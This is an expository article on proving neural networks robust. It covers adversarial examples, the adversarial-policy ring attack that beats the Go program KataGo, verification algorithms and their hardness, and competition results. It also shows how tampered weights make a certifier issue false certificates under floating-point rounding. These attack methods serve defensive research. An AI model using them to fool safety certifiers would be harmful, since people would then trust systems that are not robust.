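# Guaranteeing the robustness of neural networks, with and without a theory of how they learn

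## What does it mean to guarantee a learned system's robustness in advance?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Engineers choose the general form of the function, collect examples of inputs and the outputs they want, and run a procedure that automatically adjusts the settings until the outputs are mostly right. Systems built this way now help to read medical scans, steer cars and write software. They also fail in ways their builders did not foresee, sometimes because the world has changed since the examples were collected, and sometimes because somebody searched for an input that breaks them. A system is robust if its output stays acceptable under a stated set of changes to its input or surroundings. It is difficult to know that a system is robust before anyone relies on it.

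### Networks, losses and gradient descent

The plainest modern design is the feed-forward ReLU network, which passes its input through a stack of layers. Take a picture, written as a list $x$ of pixel brightnesses. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of numbers $W$ (the weights), adds a second list $b$ (the biases), and replaces every negative result with zero. The replacement step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. In the notation of Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of provable robustness, the whole computation is

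$$z_1 = x,\qquad \hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i,\qquad z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z_i),\qquad f_\theta(x) = \hat z_l .$$

The last layer skips the ReLU and outputs one score per class ("cat", "dog" and so on), and the network's prediction $c(x)$ is the class with the highest score. $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together. The ReLU lets the network divide the space of possible inputs into a huge number of regions and apply a different linear formula in each. Without it, the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication followed by a single addition.

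Training means finding a good $\theta$. The engineers first define a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that is large when the network's outputs on the training examples are far from the desired ones and small when they are close. They start from random weights and compute the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Then they take a small step the other way:

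$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. For a network with one weight $\theta$ and loss $\theta^2$, the gradient is $2\theta$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ a weight that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on towards zero. Real training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, but otherwise uses this rule or a close variant.

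AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes training a large model as repeating simple update rules for millions of steps over billions of parameters, and notes that the field lacks a concise theory predicting the result. The result is hard to predict partly because the training examples determine the network's behaviour only on the inputs they contain, and infinitely many functions agree on those examples but differ elsewhere. The function a training run produces depends on its implicit bias, the tendency of the procedure to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Even two runs with the same architecture can produce qualitatively different solutions.

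### Robustness at a point

That freedom away from the training examples causes two problems, distribution shift and adversarial examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use, as when a driving system trained on dry roads is first used in snow. It can happen without anyone intending it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the network get it wrong. The change can be too small to see on a display or hear through a loudspeaker, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees. The tutorial adds that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, which is why a network can score very well on ordinary inputs and still be easy to fool.

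A guarantee has to state exactly which changes it covers. The usual way is to choose a measure of distance between inputs and a size $\varepsilon$. A network is then robust at the input $x$ if

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon:\quad c(x')=c(x).$$

The distance $\|x'-x\|$ might be the largest change to any single pixel, or the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. The same $\varepsilon$ describes very different sets of pictures under the two measures. The phrase "for every" matters most in the formula, because it makes the guarantee a worst-case claim that a single exception would disprove.

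A certificate is a computed proof that the formula holds at a given input, and its radius is the largest change it covers. The radius is easy to calculate for a linear classifier that picks one of two classes by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. The distance from $x$ to the nearest point where the decision flips is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|$. With $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and $x=(1,0)$, this is $3/5$, so no change of length below 0.6 can alter the prediction. Deep networks have no such formula, and finding their exact radius can take an impractical amount of computation, so practical methods usually prove a smaller radius.

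A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, a certificate for that picture guarantees that the network will make the same mistake on every similar picture. Certifying correctness would require access to the right answer at the moment of use, and Brau and colleagues point out that no current method comes close to that. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a stated radius. This statistic covers only a finite test set, so each new input still needs its own certificate.

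A network can be robust without being certifiable. One trained on heavily distorted pictures may be very hard to fool, yet there may be no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is always easy to certify, but if its decision boundary runs close to the data, it will be fragile and its certificates will cover only tiny perturbations. When comparing methods, a low certified accuracy can therefore reflect either a weak network or a weak proof technique.

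### Why testing proves little

The gap between testing and proof is easiest to see if robustness becomes a minimisation problem, as it does in the survey by Li and colleagues. Let $y$ be the correct class and $y'$ any other. The quantity of interest is the smallest lead that $y$ has over $y'$ anywhere within the allowed distance:

$$M(y,y') = \min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big[f_\theta(x')_y - f_\theta(x')_{y'}\big].$$

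If $M$ is positive for every rival class, the network is right at $x$ and throughout the region. A tester or an attacker searches the region for an input where the lead is negative. Finding one shows that the network is not robust at $x$, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is robust, because the lead may be lower at inputs the search didn't check. A proof instead establishes a lower bound on the lead across the whole region. If that bound is positive, no attack of the stated size can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

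Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly. An attack breaks 120 of those 900, and a proof method certifies 700 of them as robust. The network is then both correct and robust on between 70% and 78% of the test pictures. The remaining 80 correctly classified pictures are undecided. For each one, either a better attack would break it or a better proof would certify it. A proof method that fails only when a counterexample exists would leave no pictures undecided, but its running time can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

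Testing every input is infeasible. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if each number can only go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, that one picture has more than $10^{1465}$ variants.

Defences that rest on testing have the same weakness. The best-known is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and train it to resist the attacks they find. Because they cannot find the worst attack at every step, they minimise an underestimate of the true worst-case loss. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in the field, in which someone proposes a defence and shows that it stops the known attacks, and then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens it.

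### The Go programs

The most striking case comes from the board game Go, partly because robustness seemed likely there. KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, learned by playing against itself, so it had faced an opponent trying to beat it in every game. It plays far above human level. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played it in 2026, the organisers gave him a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the match roughly even (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues had trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99%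 for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it, without computer help, to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had played and studied with KataGo for years had ever exploited the flaw.

Like other tested defences, the repairs to KataGo were beaten by new attacks. From December 2022 KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the repaired networks, but after further training the adversary won 47%, even with KataGo searching more deeply. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined later KataGo networks with more of this training and found that a new adversary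 still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, at a very high search setting. They also ran nine rounds of an arms race in which attacker and defender took turns training. The final defender lost 81% of its games, at a moderate search setting, to a fresh adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing budget. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other strong programs that lose to the ring attack, all built on convolutional networks, which process a board in small local patches. So the team finally tried training a program on a transformer, which relates every part of the board to every other part, but the ring attack beat it too.

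KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the repair experiments. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, the number of possible kinds is combinatorially large, and skill at ordinary capturing fights does not seem to carry over to them. If that is right, the adversary wins by deliberately causing a distribution shift. The repairs did make new attacks harder to find. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut the attack's success probability from about 70% to 24%, but they measured this on 24 recorded games, not against an adversary trained to beat the new network. The main KataGo training run switched to transformers in August 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test of those networks against freshly trained adversaries.

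It is also hard to say what a guarantee should cover in Go, because the "change" is an opponent's whole way of playing and there is no small distance $\varepsilon$ to limit it. Tseng and colleagues had to redefine robustness, for instance as never making a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. That goal is sensible, but it is far from a formula that a computer could check.

### Two meanings of "in advance"

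A proof that rules out a failure in advance can come at two very different stages. One is after training and before deployment, when the weights are fixed and the network is an explicit function. Anyone who has the weights can then, in principle, calculate what the function does across a whole region of inputs. This is a guarantee on the finished network. The proof doesn't depend on whether the weights came from gradient descent or a random number generator. The guarantee applies only to those weights, so if engineers train the network further, they have to compute it again.

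The other time to give a guarantee is before training, when no weights exist. A training procedure $T$ takes an architecture $A$, a dataset $D$ and random choices $s$, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and produces weights $T(A,D,s)$. A guarantee before training is a claim that for every $s$, or nearly every $s$, the network with these weights will be robust. Unless the architecture rules out bad weights, proving this seems to require a theory of training, a mathematical account of how architecture, data and learning rule determine the function the network learns. AISI argues that developers who could forecast when a training run will go wrong could step in before it causes harm and before they have paid for it, whereas checking the finished network only lets them reject what they have already built.

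The two kinds of guarantee can also differ in strength. Much of the existing theory that applies before training is average-case, meaning that it bounds the error on typical inputs drawn from a distribution, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. KataGo's superb average play, for example, did not protect it from attackers. The central question is how much worst-case robustness anyone can guarantee without a complete theory of gradient descent, either from the finished weights or from the training recipe alone, and whether another way of training would make such guarantees easier to get.

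## Can a finished network be proved robust without knowing how it was trained?

A finished network can in principle be proved robust without knowing how it was trained, because a proof needs only the architecture and the final weights. Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, at an annual contest called VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that each verifier receives a file containing the network, a file stating the property to prove, and a time limit. Neither file includes the training data or a record of the training run.

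The obstacle is the amount of computation. A verifier can prove the property, produce a counterexample (an allowed input that breaks the property), or give up. It is sound if it never reports a proof of something false, and complete if, given enough time, it never gives up. The fastest methods are sound but incomplete. They calculate a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on the allowed inputs. They give up if any part of that range is unacceptable, even though the network may never produce the unacceptable outputs. Much of the work in this field tries to narrow the range without making the calculation too slow.

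### Interval bounds

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods work:

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The two neurons are $A=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ and $B=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The network predicts the positive class when $g$ is above 0, and the aim is to certify its prediction at $x=1$, where $A=2$, $B=1$ and $g=1$. The graph of $g$ is flat at 0 up to $x=-1$, rises to 1 at $x=0$ and stays there. The prediction therefore flips at $x=-1$, so the true radius is 2. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with 3,072 inputs, so a verifier has to find the radius by calculation.

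The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, pushes a range of values through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a layer computes $y=Wx+b$ and each input lies between a lower limit $l_x$ and an upper limit $u_x$. The smallest possible output takes the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative:

$$l_y=W^+l_x+W^-u_x+b,\qquad u_y=W^+u_x+W^-l_x+b,$$

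where $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative weights. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

If $x$ can move by up to $\varepsilon\le 1$, then $A$ lies between $2-\varepsilon$ and $2+\varepsilon$, and $B$ lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The lower bound on $g$ is the smallest $A$ minus the largest $B$:

$$(2-\varepsilon)-(1+\varepsilon)=1-2\varepsilon.$$

This bound is positive only for $\varepsilon<0.5$, so the method certifies a quarter of the true radius. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest value of $A$, at the left end of the range, with the largest value of $B$, at the right end, and no single input is at both ends.

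Such losses grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this by using intervals for some intermediate steps of a tighter method. The final bounds moved by about 2.5 to 5.6 in four-layer networks and by as much as 792 in a six-layer network, which is probably far larger than any difference between class scores.

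### Linear bounds that keep track of the input

The CROWN family of methods avoids most of this loss by writing each bound as a linear formula in the original input. In the example, both neurons stay on as long as $\varepsilon\le 1$. A ReLU that is always on leaves its input unchanged, so the formula is exact and gives $g=(x+1)-x=1$. The $x$ terms cancel, which is impossible when a method keeps only a range for each neuron.

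Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, $B$ is on for some allowed inputs and off for others, and no single linear formula describes it. CROWN traps it between two straight lines instead. If the number $z$ entering a ReLU can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, then

$$\lambda z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}(z-l),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range. The lower line passes through zero, and the method can choose its slope $\lambda$. Because $g$ subtracts $B$, a lower bound on $g$ uses the upper line for $B$. For $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 2, $A$ is still always on, and the bound is

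$$g(x)\;\ge\;(x+1)-\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}\,(x-1+\varepsilon).$$

The right-hand side increases with $x$, so its minimum is at the left end, $x=1-\varepsilon$, where it equals $2-\varepsilon$. This is positive for every $\varepsilon$ below 2, so CROWN certifies the full radius of 2. A cruder linear method, which uses a plain range for any neuron that can switch, would certify a radius of only 1, so the other half comes from the slanted upper line.

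In a deep network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until the formula contains only the original inputs. The formula is then easy to minimise by setting each input to one end of its range.

CROWN solves this example completely, so a slightly harder one is needed to show its limits. Add a quarter to the score:

$$h(x)=g(x)+\tfrac14 .$$

Since $g$ is never negative, $h$ is at least $\tfrac14$ everywhere, so the prediction never changes and the true radius is unlimited. Intervals certify a radius of 0.625. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2, $A$ can also switch off, so CROWN has to bound it from below with a line. With slope $\lambda=1$, the lower bound on $h$ is $2.25-\varepsilon$, which gives a certified radius of 2.25.

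A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to make the bound as tight as possible. The best slope here is $(1+\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$, which extends the radius to about 2.35. α-CROWN finds good slopes by following a gradient, much as training does. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search yields a smaller certified radius but doesn't invalidate the proof.

### Branch and bound

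No choice of lines raises the radius of $h$ much above 2.35, because the same lines have to cover both the on and off states of a neuron. Branch and bound treats the two states as separate cases.

We can split $h$ on whether neuron $B$ is on. If $B$ is on, then $x\ge 0$, so $A$ is on too, the $x$ terms cancel, and $h=1.25$. If $B$ is off, it contributes nothing, and $A$ can't be negative, so $h\ge 0.25$. The score is positive in both cases, so this single split proves robustness at every radius $\varepsilon$.

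Larger networks usually need many splits. When a case stays undecided, the verifier splits it again on another neuron, and continues until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. The method is complete for ReLU networks because a network whose neurons all have fixed states is a linear function. But $n$ neurons that can switch can produce up to $2^n$ cases. To get through them faster, the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. It builds the conditions "this neuron is on" and "this neuron is off" into the bounds through extra adjustable numbers, the β in its name, so it doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every case.

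The function $h$ is a small version of the networks that Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) use to test verifiers in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. These networks contain many pairs of ReLUs that share an input but have different biases. The score averages the differences within the pairs and adds a positive constant, so it is always positive and the correct answer is known before any verifier runs. A method that bounds the two ReLUs of a pair separately can still return a negative lower bound, and the error can build up further as pairs are added.

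### What the hardness results rule out

The doubling of cases is probably unavoidable in general. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are a large family in which a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. A fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

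Proofs of this kind translate a known hard problem into a question about a network. The usual starting point is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause offers three alternatives. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact translation that uses four ReLUs per clause. For a formula with $m$ clauses, the largest output of the network is exactly

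$$\frac{m-u}{3},$$

where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any choice of values leaves unsatisfied. To decide whether the output can reach $m/3$ is therefore to decide whether the formula has a solution. A verifier that always answered such questions quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly.

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. A long-standing VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each has 300 neurons, which allows about $10^{90}$ combinations of on and off. The original attempts to verify their properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 queries, with a limit of under two minutes for each. The hardness result also doesn't apply to incomplete methods, because they can return no answer.

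Soltanalian shows that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not, in general, make exact verification easy, so the hard cases do not depend on weights lining up exactly. In the theorem, an adversary chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1, and each of them then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. No sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on all such networks, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. By contrast, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, is slow on specially constructed problems but fast on average after small random changes to them.

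The proof works because it is hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every choice of values violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The corresponding networks are at least $m/60$ above or below the threshold between safe and unsafe. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to $m$, but with a smaller constant, so the answer remains correct with probability at least $1-e^{-m/8}$.

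Soltanalian notes that the theorem doesn't predict how long verification takes on networks trained on real data. It also doesn't rule out fast methods when the number of inputs is fixed, when few neurons can switch, when the architecture is special, or when training happens to produce large margins. A theory of training could help in the last case. If it explained which training runs produce networks that are easy to verify, developers would know in advance when a proof will be practical.

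### What verifiers managed in 2026

Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools in the 2026 contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven a year earlier. α,β-CROWN won both times. In the main track of 2026, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second, settling 3,108. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, and describe it as "vibe-coded". The contest recorded no wrong answers from it.

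A deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It attacks the network and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without branch and bound. It proved 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982. Part of that gap is artificial, because several image benchmarks excluded the queries that plain CROWN could prove. But on a set of 1,080 queries about small sentence classifiers, SuperSimple still proved only 161 properties, while the winner proved 418.

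The winner's overall success rate of 94% is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because the people who supplied the queries wanted a useful contest. The details of the benchmarks are more informative.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Allowed change | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
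| Image generator joined to a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | small ranges of distance and noise | 20 of 21 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | camera movements such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 99 of 100 |
| Photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | from one pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 of the brightness scale per pixel value | 123 of 200 |

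Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. A network with tens of millions of parameters but only five inputs is manageable, partly because a verifier can split the input region into smaller pieces. The vision transformers have fewer parameters than any other network in the table except those of ACAS Xu, yet the winner had the most trouble with them. A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and it contains curved functions that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. These models have only two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The benchmark's designers also removed the pictures that an attack could break or a simple method could prove, so 123 of 200 is the success rate on the harder cases that remained, not on typical pictures.

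The allowed changes are all small. The transformer benchmark lets each pixel's brightness values go up or down by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The MetaRoom properties include camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre.

A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 test pictures for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, and 1,433 of those came from one wide network that had to withstand changes of 2/255. The verifier certified 60.28% of that network's test pictures and timed out on 14.33%, so the network's true robust accuracy could be between about 60% and 75%.

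Frontier language models are far larger. Their developers generally don't publish parameter counts, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the contest's transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), one of the more ambitious attempts with a language model, bounds the next-word prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Part of that bound is estimated from samples and then doubled for safety, so the result isn't a proof in the sense used here.

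Memory is one practical barrier to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its weights take up about 4 gigabytes, but a CROWN calculation on a batch of inputs needed nearly 27. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each one used. More hardware can solve the memory problem, but it can't keep up with the number of cases to check, which doubles with every split.

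### From the proof to the running system

A proof about a network's mathematical function can fail to apply to the program that runs it, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round after nearly every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $x/(|x|+1)$, a function some networks use in place of smoother curves. In exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as $x$ grows. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999 when $x$ rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

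How much floating-point rounding undermines a robustness proof depends on the network's weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier whose own code had been formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. The certifier relies on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. On three ordinarily trained image networks, Murray found pairs of inputs that the certifier declared safe but the running network classified differently, but only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. Murray found no such pairs among the test images at the radii used in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3.

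Murray then deliberately altered the weights of a digit classifier to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect again at the output. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, the huge intermediate numbers cause rounding errors that are large compared with the real signal. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test digits correctly, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 pictures, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same alteration to a network for small colour photographs produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

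This qualifies the claim that a guarantee on the finished network holds wherever the weights came from. The mathematical proof still holds, but whether it applies to the running program may depend on whether somebody has tampered with the weights. (A later section covers weights that conceal other kinds of behaviour.) The remedy still needs no knowledge of training. Murray calculates from the weights how far rounding can push the outputs, and requires that much extra margin before issuing a certificate. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per input. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind it, but not the Python program that implements it.

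A more direct approach is to verify the software itself, including its rounding, but so far this works badly. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned the correct verdict on 11%, a wrong one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

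Network verifiers also make mistakes. In VNN-COMP 2026, a wrong answer lost fifteen times as many points as a correct one earned, and eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer. The winner gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. Another tool, Agate, gave 955, which its developer blames partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Not all of these were false proofs, because the totals include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but didn't supply a valid one. Rounding also complicates the scoring. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, such borderline cases no longer count against a proof.

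False proofs are the more worrying kind of error, because the contest can detect one only when somebody finds a counterexample. On the benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries and received full marks, although the winner managed only 123. The scores don't show whether ACT has a better method for transformers or whether some of its proofs are false. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the designers of the transformer benchmark warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most pictures with known counterexamples.

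Troxell and colleagues built their networks with known answers partly for this reason, and the tests revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers. A stronger safeguard is to make the verifier write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built such a checker for Marabou, another well-known verifier. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope eventually to require checkable proofs from all entrants. Such proofs would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, since users would no longer have to trust code that an AI agent wrote.

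Finally, a verifier can correctly report that a network violates the robustness property even when the network's answer is reasonable. The usual property requires the label to stay the same everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of an input, but sometimes the label should change. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that α,β-CROWN altered until the network read it as a 6, and the altered digit does look like a 6. To estimate how often this happens, they first used a panel of other classifiers as a stand-in for a human expert, then checked the results by hand for one network of each type. By their counts, the network's new answer was defensible in 79 of 695 counterexamples for handwritten digits, or about 11% (the paper prints 12.86%), and in 35 of 615 for small colour photographs, or just under 6%.

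Most counterexamples were therefore real failures, but the standard property does make networks look somewhat less robust than they are. Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser property, which allows any label that at least three of nine classifiers assign to the original digit. With this property, the number of pictures that α,β-CROWN could prove robust on the same digit network rose only from 294 to 307. The looser property's acceptable labels also come from other neural networks, which can be wrong too.

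## Can a network be built so that every prediction carries a guarantee?

Engineers can build a classifier that attaches a certificate to every prediction, but the certified radius may be close to zero. Getting useful radii without losing too much accuracy is harder. Verifying a given network often takes too long, so other methods change the network, or how it arrives at an answer, to make a proof easier. Certified training adjusts the weights so that verifiers succeed on more inputs. Lipschitz-bounded networks use layers that cannot magnify a change in their input. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common prediction.

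### Training against the interval bound

Where adversarial training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss, certified training brings in an overestimate. The true worst-case loss lies between the two:

$$L_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(x')\;\le\;L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Engineers compute the overestimate with interval bound propagation. They find the smallest lead the correct class could have over each rival class, given the intervals, and calculate the loss from those leads.

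For the network $g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from the previous section, at $x=1$ with $\varepsilon=1$, every allowed input gives $g=1$. A common loss for two classes is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the lead of the correct class, so the true worst-case loss is $\ln(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.31. The intervals allow a lead as low as $1-2\varepsilon=-1$, which gives a loss of about 1.31. Training to reduce this larger figure changes the network even though all its decisions in this region are right. For example, it would help to delete the second neuron, which leaves $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$. The new network makes the same decisions as $g$, since both are positive whenever $x$ is above −1, but intervals now certify the full radius of 2 instead of 0.5.

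Training on intervals alone costs a lot of accuracy. The width of an interval grows with the absolute size of the weights it passes through, so a network can keep its intervals narrow only by keeping its weights small, and that limits what it can learn. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare several remedies. One of the strongest, MTL-IBP, mixes the two losses:

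$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives adversarial training and $\alpha=1$ gives pure interval training. For $g$, $\alpha=0.5$ gives a loss of 0.81. Another method, SABR, runs an attack and then computes intervals only over a small box around the input the attack found.

These mixed losses can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. The guarantee still holds because it comes from a verifier that engineers run on the finished network, and certified training only changes how often that verifier succeeds.

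Networks trained with CROWN's much tighter bounds are usually worse than networks trained with intervals. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the relative smoothness of the interval loss, which makes it easier for gradient descent to minimize. Training can also tighten the intervals, as deleting the neuron did in the example.

Recent work tries to recover some of the lost accuracy by training the network to imitate a second one, the teacher. The teacher is adversarially trained, which makes it hard to fool, but it is also hard to verify. De Palma trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, match its output probabilities instead and don't use the teacher in the interval calculation. In a like-for-like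 comparison, matching outputs raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over matching features.

### Layers that cannot magnify a change

Certified training still leaves some predictions undecided when the verifier runs out of time. A network with a known Lipschitz constant $L$ avoids this problem, because moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$. If the network decides between two classes by the sign of a single score $f(x)$, its decision is therefore the same for every input less than $|f(x)|/L$ away from $x$.

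With one score per class, a single change can lower the winner's score and raise a rival's, so the formula needs an extra factor. Brau and colleagues give the certificate as

$$R(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{2^{1/q}\,L},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $F_y$ is the highest score and $p$ identifies the measure of distance. For straight-line distance, $p=q=2$ and the factor is $\sqrt2$. For the largest change to any single pixel value, $p=\infty$, $q=1$ and the factor is 2. Everything in the formula except $L$ comes from running the network once.

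The simplest way to bound $L$ is to multiply the constants of the layers. A ReLU has a constant of 1. For straight-line distance, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its table of weights can stretch a list of numbers. In $g$, the first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x+1,\,x)$. Moving $x$ by 1 moves both numbers by 1, so the pair moves a distance of $\sqrt2$. The last layer subtracts one number from the other, which can also stretch a change by up to $\sqrt2$. The product is 2 and $g(1)=1$, so the certificate is $1/2$, while the true radius is 2.

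A third of this gap of 1.5 arises because the product is higher than the steepest slope of $g$. That slope is only 1, since the first layer never produces a change in the direction that the last layer stretches most. With the exact constant of 1, the certificate would be 1. The rest of the gap arises because a single constant allows for the steepest slope everywhere, although $g$ is flat between 0 and 1.

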